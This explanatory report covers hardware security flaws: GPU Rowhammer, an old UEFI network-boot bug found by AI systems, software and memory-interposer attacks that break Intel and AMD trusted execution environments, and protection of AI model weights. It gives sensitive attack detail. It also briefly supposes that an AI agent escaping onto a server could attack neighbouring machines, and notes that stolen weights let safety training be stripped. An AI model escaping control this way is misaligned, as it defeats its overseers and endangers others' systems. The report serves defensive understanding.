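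After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised turning on error correction. Lin and colleagues had also recommended it, although it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% in tests. About a year later, the same Toronto group defeated error correction with a new attack, GPUThor, which gave an ordinary program full control of the computer on four Nvidia workstation cards with the protection on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor hammers memory 6.6 times as intensively as earlier attacks. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

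*GPUThor* (Root, 2026) is more cautious and calls the attack partially effective and largely theoretical. All four cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the largest AI models usually run on data-centre chips that use another type, HBM. Newer HBM corrects single flips inside the chip. This makes an attack harder, but it could also have hidden flips from the researchers who tested the A100. Cloud companies can avoid much of the risk by giving each customer a whole card or a separate section of its memory, so that an attacker's rows are never next to anyone else's.

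## Boot firmware: an 18-year-old flaw found by two AI systems

All the attacks described so far begin on a running computer, but a computer is also vulnerable in the seconds while it starts, before the operating system and its defences have loaded. In 2026, AI systems at Google and Anthropic both found the same 18-year-old bug in the code that starts most servers. The bug lets an attacker take control during those seconds, and server makers were still releasing fixes for it in December.

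### How a computer checks its own software

Most PCs and servers start with firmware that follows a standard called UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface). The standard includes Secure Boot, which requires every piece of code in the startup sequence to have a signature from an authority the machine trusts. Whoever approves the code creates the signature with a secret key, and the computer checks it with a matching public key. If someone has changed even one bit of the code, the check fails. A typical machine starts like this:

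1. The processor runs code built into the chip, called boot ROM (read-only memory). On machines with hardware-verified boot, this stage checks the firmware against a key that the maker has permanently stored in the chip.
2. The UEFI firmware prepares the memory and devices, then checks the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system's kernel.
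4. The kernel starts and takes control of the machine.

Engineers call this a chain of trust. Each stage checks only the next one, so an attacker who controls the firmware can make it skip the check on the bootloader. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns that code running this early can load malicious kernel components that survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

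A valid signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still contain bugs. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* describes 11 old "shims", small bootloaders that Microsoft signed so that other companies' software could start under Secure Boot. Some dated from 2013, and the shims accepted later programs with well-known flaws. An attacker could copy an old shim onto a machine and use it to start unsigned code. The security company ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*.

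Makers can fix firmware because it sits in rewritable memory on the motherboard. Boot ROM is part of the chip, so a bug there normally lasts as long as the chip does. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a boot-ROM flaw in iPhones from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not fix it in phones already sold.

### The flaw in EDK II

Few hardware makers write UEFI firmware from scratch. Most start with EDK II, open-source code from the TianoCore project. Nearly all independent firmware suppliers, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, use it extensively, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026). Microsoft's hardened version, Project Mu, contained the bug too.

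The bug, CVE-2026-97631, is in the driver for PXE, a way of loading an operating system over the network instead of from a local disk. Companies use PXE to set up many servers at once. During a PXE boot, the driver listens for network error messages and copies each one into a 504-byte field. According to Infobae, relaying TianoCore's advisory, the length check is wrong, so when a message is too long for the field, the driver copies the extra bytes too.

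The driver also miscalculates where to put the pieces of a message that arrives in parts. After each piece, it should move forward by the length of that piece, but instead it moves by the total length received so far. If three pieces of 100 bytes arrive, the third should start at byte 200 but starts at byte 300.

This buffer overflow starts in the 504-byte field, which is inside a larger structure, so memory tagging would probably miss any extra bytes that stayed within that structure. CHERI would catch them only with its optional bounds for each field. Nobody appears to have tested either defence on this bug.

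An attacker needs no password but must reach the machine while it boots over the network, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Crashing the machine is easy, but running code on it also requires knowing which firmware build it uses. Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, a firmware security company, says an attacker must adapt the exploit to each model, version and configuration (TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*). Computers that start from their own disks, including nearly all home PCs, are not exposed in this way.

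Reports differ on where the attacker must be. Infobae writes that the message can come from any distance across a network, while TecnoAndroid describes an attacker with some control of the local network. If a company installs its servers on an isolated network, the attacker must already be inside that network. That could be a dishonest employee or, potentially, an AI agent running on a neighbouring server.

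Google's engineers showed that an attacker could start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still switched on. Their test code repaired the memory it had damaged, so the machine did not crash, and then altered the firmware's signature checks.

The attack code disappears at the next restart, but it can install other malware that stays. HD Moore, who created the Metasploit hacking toolkit, told reporters that an attacker might also break disk encryption. At that point in startup, the firmware still has access to the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that can hold the disk's keys. TecnoAndroid reports that the attack can also bypass attestation, the hardware's signed record of the code it is running.

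### Why people missed it

The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Developers carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer internet protocol, in November 2010, which is why the first reports called the bug 16 years old. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that maintainers had revised the code four times and that it had been through security audits and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs.

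The security company Quarkslab had found nine other vulnerabilities in the same networking package in what it called a "cursory inspection", and published them in January 2024. TecnoAndroid reports that several fuzzing projects followed, and they evidently missed this bug too. The package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

Boot firmware also contains a lot of code to check. Binarly (2026), another firmware security company, reconstructed the source code of one laptop's UEFI firmware and counted 7.1 million lines of C. The same method gave 6.5 million lines for a standard build of the Linux kernel.

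Google's firmware team found the bug in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible bugs, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. An unreleased Anthropic research model found the bug in early September from the source code alone. It also wrote a fix, tests and detection rules, which Anthropic's researchers checked before the fix went to the maintainers. Both companies say the discoveries were independent, but outsiders cannot verify this, particularly since a public code change revealed the bug in the same month as Anthropic's discovery.

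The case is good evidence that AI can find bugs in boot code that experts have missed for years, but much weaker evidence that an AI audit is thorough, because it doesn't show how many similar bugs either company's system overlooked. The security company Forescout measured this for a system it built around Claude models, in tests on the network code of embedded devices. The system found 66 new vulnerabilities but rediscovered only 33 of 82 known ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026). It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic, the kind of bug found in EDK II.

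### From the fix to the server

The discoverers had agreed to keep the bug secret until January 2027 so that companies could prepare updates, but AMI revealed it in September by publishing a code change that described and fixed it (ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость*). ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) lists the dates of several fixes.

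| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google finds the bug |
| Early September | Anthropic finds the bug |
| September | AMI's code change reveals it |
| 15 October | EDK II receives the fix |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 26 October | Microsoft fixes Project Mu |
| 30 October | Amazon fixes one version of its Linux system |
| 11–13 November | Dates on HPE's repaired server firmware |

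Amazon's fix may not help physical servers, because updates to an operating system's firmware package repair only virtual machines. Among the dated fixes listed for physical servers, HPE's builds are the earliest. They came about four weeks after the EDK II fix and six months after Google found the bug.

The fix is small, but it has to pass through several companies. Suppliers such as AMI add it to their versions of the firmware. Computer makers then build and test an update for each model they sell. Finally, the operator has to install the update and restart each server, which interrupts whatever is running on it.

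Makers have good reason to test carefully, since Microsoft warns that fixes to boot code are complex and can leave a device unusable. A notice by Sarvepalli for CERT/CC shows the same chain for another Secure Boot flaw. AMI replied the day after CERT/CC notified it in April 2026, and in a July statement the computer maker GIGABYTE describes building AMI's patch into its own firmware and verifying it.

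Chipmakers can do little to speed this up. AMD refers customers to the company that made their computer. Intel says none of its supported products are affected, but computer makers may have added the faulty component. A company that controls more of the machine may be able to act faster. The server maker Oxide, which designs its hardware and software together, is using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find and patch bugs in its code, starting with the firmware.

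Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup reports that the company estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes. Some machines will probably never get the fix. Supermicro offers repaired firmware for many of its older boards only on request, and Moore expects the bug to remain in unsupported systems indefinitely.

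Operators can protect many machines sooner by turning off network boot on servers that start from their own disks. Speed matters because attackers can study the published fix. By early December, ThreatRoundup had found reports of exploit code in three public repositories, but no reports of real attacks.

### How long to keep a bug secret

Google's discovery stayed secret for about four months before Anthropic's model found the same bug. An attacker with a similar model might have found it too. On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would give makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious bugs before it publishes them. The new limit applies to bugs reported from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, will also move to 30 days, but not until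 January 2028.

A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the bug anyway, and it presses slow manufacturers to fix it sooner. But a firmware fix takes far longer than 30 days to reach most servers, so publishing on schedule would expose many machines that their owners could not yet update. Anthropic says it will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. If server firmware qualifies, owners could have more time to update before the flaw is published.

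### Other boot code and the chips beneath it

AI had found bugs in boot code before 2026. In 2024 a tool from Eclypsium found a buffer overflow in Phoenix firmware for Intel processors, used by Lenovo, Dell, Acer and HP. The bug was in code that configures the Trusted Platform Module, and attackers could use it to bypass the module's protection (SweClockers' *Sårbarhet upptäckt i UEFI-mjukvara på Intel-moderkort*).

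The following year, Microsoft used its Security Copilot to help find 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders. SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot* shows that this still required much human checking. When Microsoft's researchers asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in one bootloader, three were false alarms and one was not exploitable. The fifth was a serious bug, which the researchers used to look for similar errors elsewhere. They estimated that the AI saved them about a week.

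Mythos Preview later found a bug in U-Boot, which is common in embedded devices and is one of the same three bootloaders. U-Boot relied on a file's stated size and could write about 20 megabytes past the end of a memory block, giving an attacker full control of the device. The dates in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89*, the public record of the bug, show that Anthropic also contributed to the delay. It logged the bug on 30 March but did not send it to the maintainers until 8 May, 39 days later. The maintainers then released a patch in 29 days.

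All these bugs are in code that makers can replace, so they don't show whether AI can find flaws in silicon. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says the company plans to use Mythos Preview to scan its drivers and firmware and to do "exploratory work on select hardware".

Current methods may work on boot ROM because it contains ordinary machine instructions. Forescout's system could examine compiled software without the source code, but this cost about six times as much and took twice as long. Circuits are harder for outsiders to study because most chipmakers keep their designs secret.

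## Trusted execution environments and cheap attacks on memory

A cloud provider controls the boot firmware and hypervisor on its servers, so its customers have to trust it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that is meant to shield a program or virtual machine from the computer's operator, so that customers can process secrets on a rented machine without trusting the provider. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers repeatedly broke Intel's and AMD's server TEEs, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with a home-made circuit board that cost less than $50.

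### What the customer gets

Intel and AMD offer three such systems for servers. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects a section of a program, called an enclave, which neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read. Developers put only the most sensitive code and data there, such as the part that handles encryption keys, and they have to design or modify the program to use the enclave.

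Intel's newer TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside without extensive changes. The industry prefers this approach. Intel announced in October 2026 that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will keep issuing security updates for SGX into the early 2030s. It explains the phase-out by saying that TDX is easier to deploy, and does not mention security as a reason.

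Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists uses of TEEs, including keeping cryptocurrency transactions confidential, training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats.

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, lists what an SEV-SNP customer still has to trust: the hardware, its microcode, the firmware of a small security processor inside the chip, and the software that the customer puts in the virtual machine. AMD explicitly excludes the hypervisor and the UEFI boot firmware from this list. So even an attacker who used the 18-year-old EDK II bug to take over an SEV-SNP server should not be able to read a protected virtual machine on it.

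A trusted execution environment (TEE) stops the operator from looking inside, but it adds no barrier to keep a program inside from escaping.

### Memory encryption and attestation

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. Data inside the processor is hard to reach, but main memory sits on separate modules, and the hypervisor normally has access to all of it. The TEE protects the hospital's data there as follows:

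1. When the hospital's virtual machine starts, the processor sets up an encryption key for it and keeps the key inside the chip.
2. The processor works on unencrypted data. When the data leaves for main memory, a circuit encrypts it with the virtual machine's key.
3. When the processor needs the data again, the same circuit decrypts it.
4. A separate check stops the hypervisor from altering the virtual machine's memory or rearranging its pages.

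AMD and Intel carry out the last step differently. AMD's hardware checks every memory access against the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. Intel uses the TDX module, trusted firmware that manages the virtual machine's page tables and keeps them encrypted.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because a dishonest operator could load a different virtual machine with a spying program in it, or use a server with no TEE at all. The hospital therefore asks for attestation, which takes four steps:

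1. While the virtual machine loads, the hardware calculates a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of its starting software. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes too.
2. The hospital requests a report. A trusted part of the processor puts the measurement in the report and signs it with a secret key.
3. The hospital uses a certificate from the chipmaker to check that the signature comes from a genuine processor. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects.
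4. If everything matches, the hospital sends the key that unlocks the patient records.

TDX and SEV-SNP also have a debug mode, which lets the operator read a virtual machine's memory so that developers can find bugs. Customers leave it off for real work. Several of the attacks below work largely by switching it on without the customer noticing.

### Attacks with software alone

In principle, an operator who never touches the server's circuits should get nothing from a TEE. Researchers disproved this for both makers in 2026.

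*StackWarp* (2026), published on 15 January by the German security research centre CISPA, describes an attack on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A running program keeps its local variables and its functions' return addresses in a region of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer marks its current place there. AMD's processors have a circuit that speeds up work on the stack, and CISPA found that the hypervisor could interfere with this circuit through an undocumented setting. If the attacker's code shared a processor core with the virtual machine, it could shift the stack pointer inside the virtual machine, which then continued with the wrong data or returned to the wrong place.

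The memory encryption worked normally, because the fault happened inside the processor, where data is unencrypted. The Hacker News reported that CISPA's researchers recovered a secret RSA-2048 key from a single faulty signature, bypassed the password checks of two common Linux programs, and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

AMD released microcode patches in July and October 2025, months before the attack became public, and CISPA says operators can load them while the server is running. Fixes for some embedded processors were due in April 2026. For virtual machines with especially high integrity needs, CISPA also advised operators to consider switching off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core.

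AMD gave the flaw a medium severity score of 4.6 out of 10. Standard scoring lowers the severity of attacks that require administrator rights. This makes much less sense for a TEE than for ordinary software, because a TEE is supposed to keep out attackers who have those rights.

Fabricked, which a team at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, attacks SEV-SNP while it is starting up. AMD's server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries every memory request to its destination. The motherboard maker's UEFI firmware sets some of the routes, because the maker knows what is connected to the board. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, so its security processor checks the initial routes before SEV-SNP starts.

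Schlüter and colleagues found two faults in this arrangement. Hostile firmware could leave some of the routes unlocked, and routing rules for devices took priority over those for main memory, even for requests from the security processor. When the security processor filled in the Reverse Map Table, its writes could therefore go to the wrong place. SEV-SNP then reported a successful start, although part of the table was missing.

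The hypervisor could now read and change the memory of any protected virtual machine. The team switched on debug mode after a virtual machine had passed attestation, so the hospital's check would have come too early to detect this. It also forged attestation reports, which let a malicious virtual machine pass for a trusted one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time, without physical access to the server or any code inside the victim's virtual machine.

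The team had reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, about eight months before publishing it. AMD fixed it with firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google has already applied the fix and customers don't need to do anything.

Some of the same researchers then developed Mior, an attack that didn't depend on the flaw AMD had fixed. *Mior* (2026) describes redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled. In the tests this was a graphics card, which could return the values it had received. The team thinks the security processor reads its writes back to check them, which would explain why startup finished without errors while part of the real table stayed empty.

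Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, though all on a single Zen 5 processor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but could not test them. AMD's list of fixes includes firmware dated 12 August, but the company did not plan to give server makers the complete platform firmware until December. The fix then has to pass through the same chain of companies as the EDK II fix.

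Mior was the third published attack in about 13 months to corrupt this table during startup. RMPocalypse had done so in October 2025. The sequence resembles the repairs for Spectre variant 2, each of which closed one route of attack but left the cause in place. In this case, the cause seems to be that the security processor has to write its most important table through a network that untrusted firmware helps to configure. Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, used a speculative-execution leak instead of a fault in the table. It extracted a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine that its discoverers had modified for the test.

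Intel's design isn't necessarily safer than AMD's, even though fewer attacks on it have been published. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both, but gave up on Intel because its method of checking the routes is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more of its startup code, which made its processors easier to examine and probably explains some of the difference.

Engineers from Google and Intel also found serious flaws in Intel's TDX during a joint five-month review in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on features added since the first version, including live migration. This moves a running virtual machine to another server, for example so that the cloud company can repair the old one. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) had already named live migration as a continuing challenge for TDX.

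The worst flaw, CVE-2025-30513, let the host turn a migratable virtual machine into one in debug mode. When a virtual machine arrives at its new server, the TDX module checks its settings and then uses them, and the host could change the settings in between. Google's engineers say in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that the host could then read the virtual machine's entire decrypted state. Migration can happen at any time, so a customer might have checked the virtual machine long before the attack.

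The review found four other vulnerabilities and 35 lesser bugs and weaknesses. On 10 February, Intel (2026) rated the advisory "high" and released firmware updates that fixed all five vulnerabilities. Microsoft separately reviewed TDX, also with an emphasis on the new features. It looked at 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's core promise of confidentiality and integrity, according to Intel.

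Much of a TDX customer's protection therefore comes from software, even though Intel supplies it with the processor. This software can have ordinary programming errors, which Intel can fix without making a new chip. But the cloud company, which the customer doesn't want to trust, has to install the fix. Intel's attestation system helps because it also shows whether the server's security updates are current. As long as the report is genuine, the customer can avoid sending secrets to an outdated machine.

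### Why server chips gave up freshness

The physical attacks exploit a design choice in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, not an implementation error. The early version of SGX, for PCs, guaranteed that memory returns the latest value written, a property called freshness, but the server versions do not.

Early SGX used a tree of hashes, or short fingerprints. In simplified form, the processor divides the protected memory into 64-byte blocks and hashes each one. It then takes the hashes in groups of eight, hashes each group, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The root stays inside the processor, where an attacker cannot change it. If someone puts an old block back into memory, its hash no longer matches the hashes above it, and the processor detects the change.

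The number of levels in the tree depends on how much memory it protects. The first SGX processors protected 128 MB, which is 2²⁷ bytes, or 2²¹ blocks of 64 bytes. Since 2²¹ = 8⁷, dividing by eight seven times leaves one hash, so the tree has 7 levels. A server with 1 TB of protected memory has 2⁴⁰ bytes, or 2³⁴ blocks, which is about 17.2 billion. Eleven levels cover only 8.6 billion blocks, so the tree needs 12.

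The tree needs only five extra levels to cover 8,192 times as much memory, but its size grows in proportion to the memory. If each hash is 8 bytes long, the lowest level adds one eighth to the memory in use, the next adds one sixty-fourth, and so on, for a total of about one seventh. That is 18 MB for the small system and 146 GB for the large one. A processor can keep much of an 18 MB tree in its cache, but most of a 146 GB tree has to stay in main memory, so many accesses need further slow reads to check the hashes, and writes eventually have to update the levels above.

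Intel left the tree out of its server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes this as a step back that let SGX protect 1 TB of memory, up from at most 512 MB on PCs, and says that protecting so much memory without losing the earlier guarantees needs more research. SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee freshness either.

Intel's replacement is also deterministic, so the same value written to the same address with the same key always produces the same encrypted text. Suppose a virtual machine stores an account balance of 500 at one address, and its encrypted form is 8F2C. When the account's owner spends 450, the virtual machine writes the new balance of 50 to that address, where it is stored as 31D7.

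An attacker who can put the old ciphertext, 8F2C, back in memory, or prevent the new one, 31D7, from arriving, restores the old balance. The processor reads 8F2C, decrypts it with the correct key and gets 500. That is a valid number, and the processor has no record that the latest value was 50. With a hash tree, the root would have changed when the virtual machine wrote 50, so reading the old value would cause an error.

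An attacker who only watches can also learn when two balances are equal, because 8F2C appears again if the balance returns to 500. Anyone who knew the earlier balance then knows the later one without having the key. Encryption that gave a different result each time would prevent this, but it would not by itself stop an attacker from putting an old value back.

### Four attacks through the memory slot

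All four attacks use an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only observes the traffic, whereas an active one alters it.

Equipment for watching the memory bus used to seem too expensive for most attackers. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone watching the bus could learn which addresses an enclave was using, because the addresses were not encrypted. Chuang and colleagues cite this work for an equipment cost of around $170,000 and call such figures vastly overestimated. They built their own setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment.

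| Attack | Made public | Memory | Type | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Active | Reading and writing of SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
| WireTap | October 2025 | DDR4 | Passive | Secret keys from SGX, including attestation keys | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Passive | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
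| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Active | On TDX, a virtual machine's memory and forged attestation; less on SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

WireTap and TEE.fail, largely the work of the same researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploit deterministic encryption. According to Intel, WireTap built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their unencrypted forms. This works when there are few possible values, as in some steps of making a digital signature. A signing program may use a number from a small table at each step, and which number it uses depends on the secret key. An observer who recognizes the encrypted form of each number can see which ones were used and reconstruct the key. In TEE.fail, one signature was enough to reveal an Intel attestation key.

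TEE.fail also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors that use ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. Earlier software attacks had relied on that access. Ciphertext hiding doesn't stop an interposer from reading the encrypted data, because the data still has to travel to the memory module.

Battering RAM, an active attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, followed BadRAM, a cheaper kind of tampering that the Leuven team published in 2024. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts. After the startup checks, it redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can copy encrypted data and put it back later. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says this gave the researchers free access to an SGX enclave's unencrypted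 data.

DDR5 handles memory commands differently, which blocks the technique behind Battering RAM. For a year, the only published attacks of this kind on DDR5 were passive and needed bulky equipment that slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits with a small board that runs at full speed and drops chosen writes. The memory keeps its old contents, as in the account balance example, and the processor does not detect the failed write.

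The most damaging use of DDRop is against TDX's page tables. When the TDX module sets up a new table, it fills the table with empty entries. If these writes disappear, the table keeps the data the attacker left there earlier, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. The attacker can switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Afterwards the attacker restores the original data, and the victim's attestation status looks unchanged.

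DDRop's effect on TDX depends on which memory integrity mode the processor uses. The default is logical integrity, but some processors also offer cryptographic integrity, which stores a check value with each block of memory. The check value depends on the encryption key, so the processor detects when the attacker's virtual machine overwrites data that belongs to another one. The researchers read a victim's memory and switched on its debug mode only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

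The stricter mode can't detect stale data, since an old block still comes with a valid old check value. An attacker can therefore still tamper with their own virtual machine, where all the data has the same key. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to replace the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement. In the stricter mode, DDRop has not exposed the memory of a virtual machine that a hospital is already running, but an attacker could trick the hospital into sending its patient records to the attacker's machine.

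The stricter mode came too late for owners of third-generation Xeon systems. Intel recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM and lists it for fifth-generation Xeon and certain Xeon 6 processors, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Battering RAM and WireTap were specific to third-generation systems.

The equipment prices leave out the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense. DDRop's $159 is the price of parts per system in a batch of ten, and it excludes development and assembly. Other attackers may not have to repeat much of the development work, because the researchers have published the circuit designs, firmware and attack code. They did so partly because this is usual in academic research, and it lets others check the result, but it also reduces the skill needed to repeat the attack.

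### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD accept that these attacks work but say that physical attacks are outside the threat model. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), states that AMD plans no mitigation for this reason. Intel did not plan to add WireTap and Battering RAM to the CVE catalogue. Both companies also said that DDRop was outside the threat model, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

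Intel and AMD set this limit before the attacks appeared. According to a 2021 paper that Intel cites, its server encryption provided limited confidentiality and no protection against replayed data if an attacker had physical access. AMD also places physical attacks out of scope in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. The limit is reasonable for many customers. A remote attacker who breaks into a hypervisor can't plug in a circuit board, and neither can an AI agent that has escaped onto the server, unless a person helps. Against these attackers, a working and fully patched TEE adds real protection.

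But the makers' limit fits poorly with the purpose of the technology. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and the provider controls physical access to the servers. DDRop needs physical access only once, briefly, and the rest of the attack runs in software. A dishonest technician or contractor could get that access, or someone could modify the memory modules before delivery. A government could also order the provider to let it in. The hospital in Berlin or Boston that chose a TEE because it did not trust its provider's government is therefore still exposed to one of the threats it was worried about.

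When a TEE's guarantees exclude physical attacks, the customer doesn't have to trust the provider's software or remote administrators, but still has to trust the security of its buildings, its staff with access to the servers, its suppliers and the authorities where the servers are located. That may be acceptable if the provider is a large cloud company with guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues similarly advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud.

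Some blockchain services are much more exposed because they let anyone join with a computer kept anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation report. The computer's owner can take their time opening it. Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on several of these services. BuilderNet uses TDX to arrange transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. A dishonest operator there could read secret settings and trade ahead of customers without detection. The Secret network shares one master key among all the computers that validate its transactions. The researchers could extract another key from a single computer's enclave, use it to obtain the master key, and read the data that the whole network was supposed to keep private.

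Each Intel server holds a key that Intel has certified as belonging to a genuine processor, and this key is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. A remote customer sees only the report and its chain of signatures, not the server. An attacker who extracts the certified key from one fully updated server can write any report and sign it on any other computer, including one without a TEE.

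Such a report passes all of the hospital's checks. The signature traces back to a genuine Intel processor, the updates are current, and the measurement is correct because the attacker copied the expected value. But the report doesn't describe the computer that will receive the patient records. Chuang and colleagues also combined their false TDX reports with a genuine report from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer, which made AI programs appear protected when they were not.

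The attacker also has to get the hospital to connect to the wrong computer. In an open network, the attacker only has to join. Elsewhere, the attacker has to divert the connection, and attestation offers limited protection against this because it shows which software is running but not where. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues examined attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for internet connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's report while the customer's data went to a compromised machine. The weakness affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages.

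Customers can reduce these risks by trusting fewer processors. Intel says server owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the machines' certificates. A hospital could then accept reports only from its own provider's servers, so a key stolen from a stranger's computer would be useless. Several blockchain services now check that a computer is in a known data centre or accept only listed processors. These measures work against outsiders but not against someone inside the data centre who installs the interposer, and the customer also has to trust whoever drew up the list.

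Fixing the problem properly requires different hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors, so the researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Moving to SEV-SNP would not restore freshness, and neither will the end of SGX, because the memory encryption in TDX also lacks freshness for customers who move there from SGX.

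## Hardware for guarding AI model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. AI companies often run their models on servers that belong to someone else, so they need to protect the weights from the server's owner, just as a hospital would need to protect patient records stored there. Nvidia has extended trusted execution environments to its graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers have also proposed two stronger devices, a secure weight module and a tamper-proof enclosure with its own supervising processor.

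### What a thief gains

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the field published in July, says that training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Anyone who steals the resulting weights gets the model's abilities without repeating the research. RAND, an American research institute, called the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

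A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is part of the weights, so someone with a copy can undo it with relatively few extra training examples, keep the model's abilities and pass the result on. A clever prompt can bypass these safeguards temporarily, but it doesn't give the attacker an unrestricted copy. Theft isn't a concern for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

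Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent across a network. But current AI chips can compute only with unencrypted weights, so a readable copy exists somewhere in the machine whenever the model is running.

RAND's 2024 report grades the protection of weights in five security levels, according to the strongest attacker a company could withstand. A company at level 1 can stop only amateurs. At level 3 it can stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at level 5 it can stop a state that has made it a priority target (Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, in the talk *Security*). The task force, a non-profit group that works on level 5, describes such an attacker in its draft standard as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

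### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The GPU doesn't provide the protection alone. It works with a processor that has a TEE such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a rented server:

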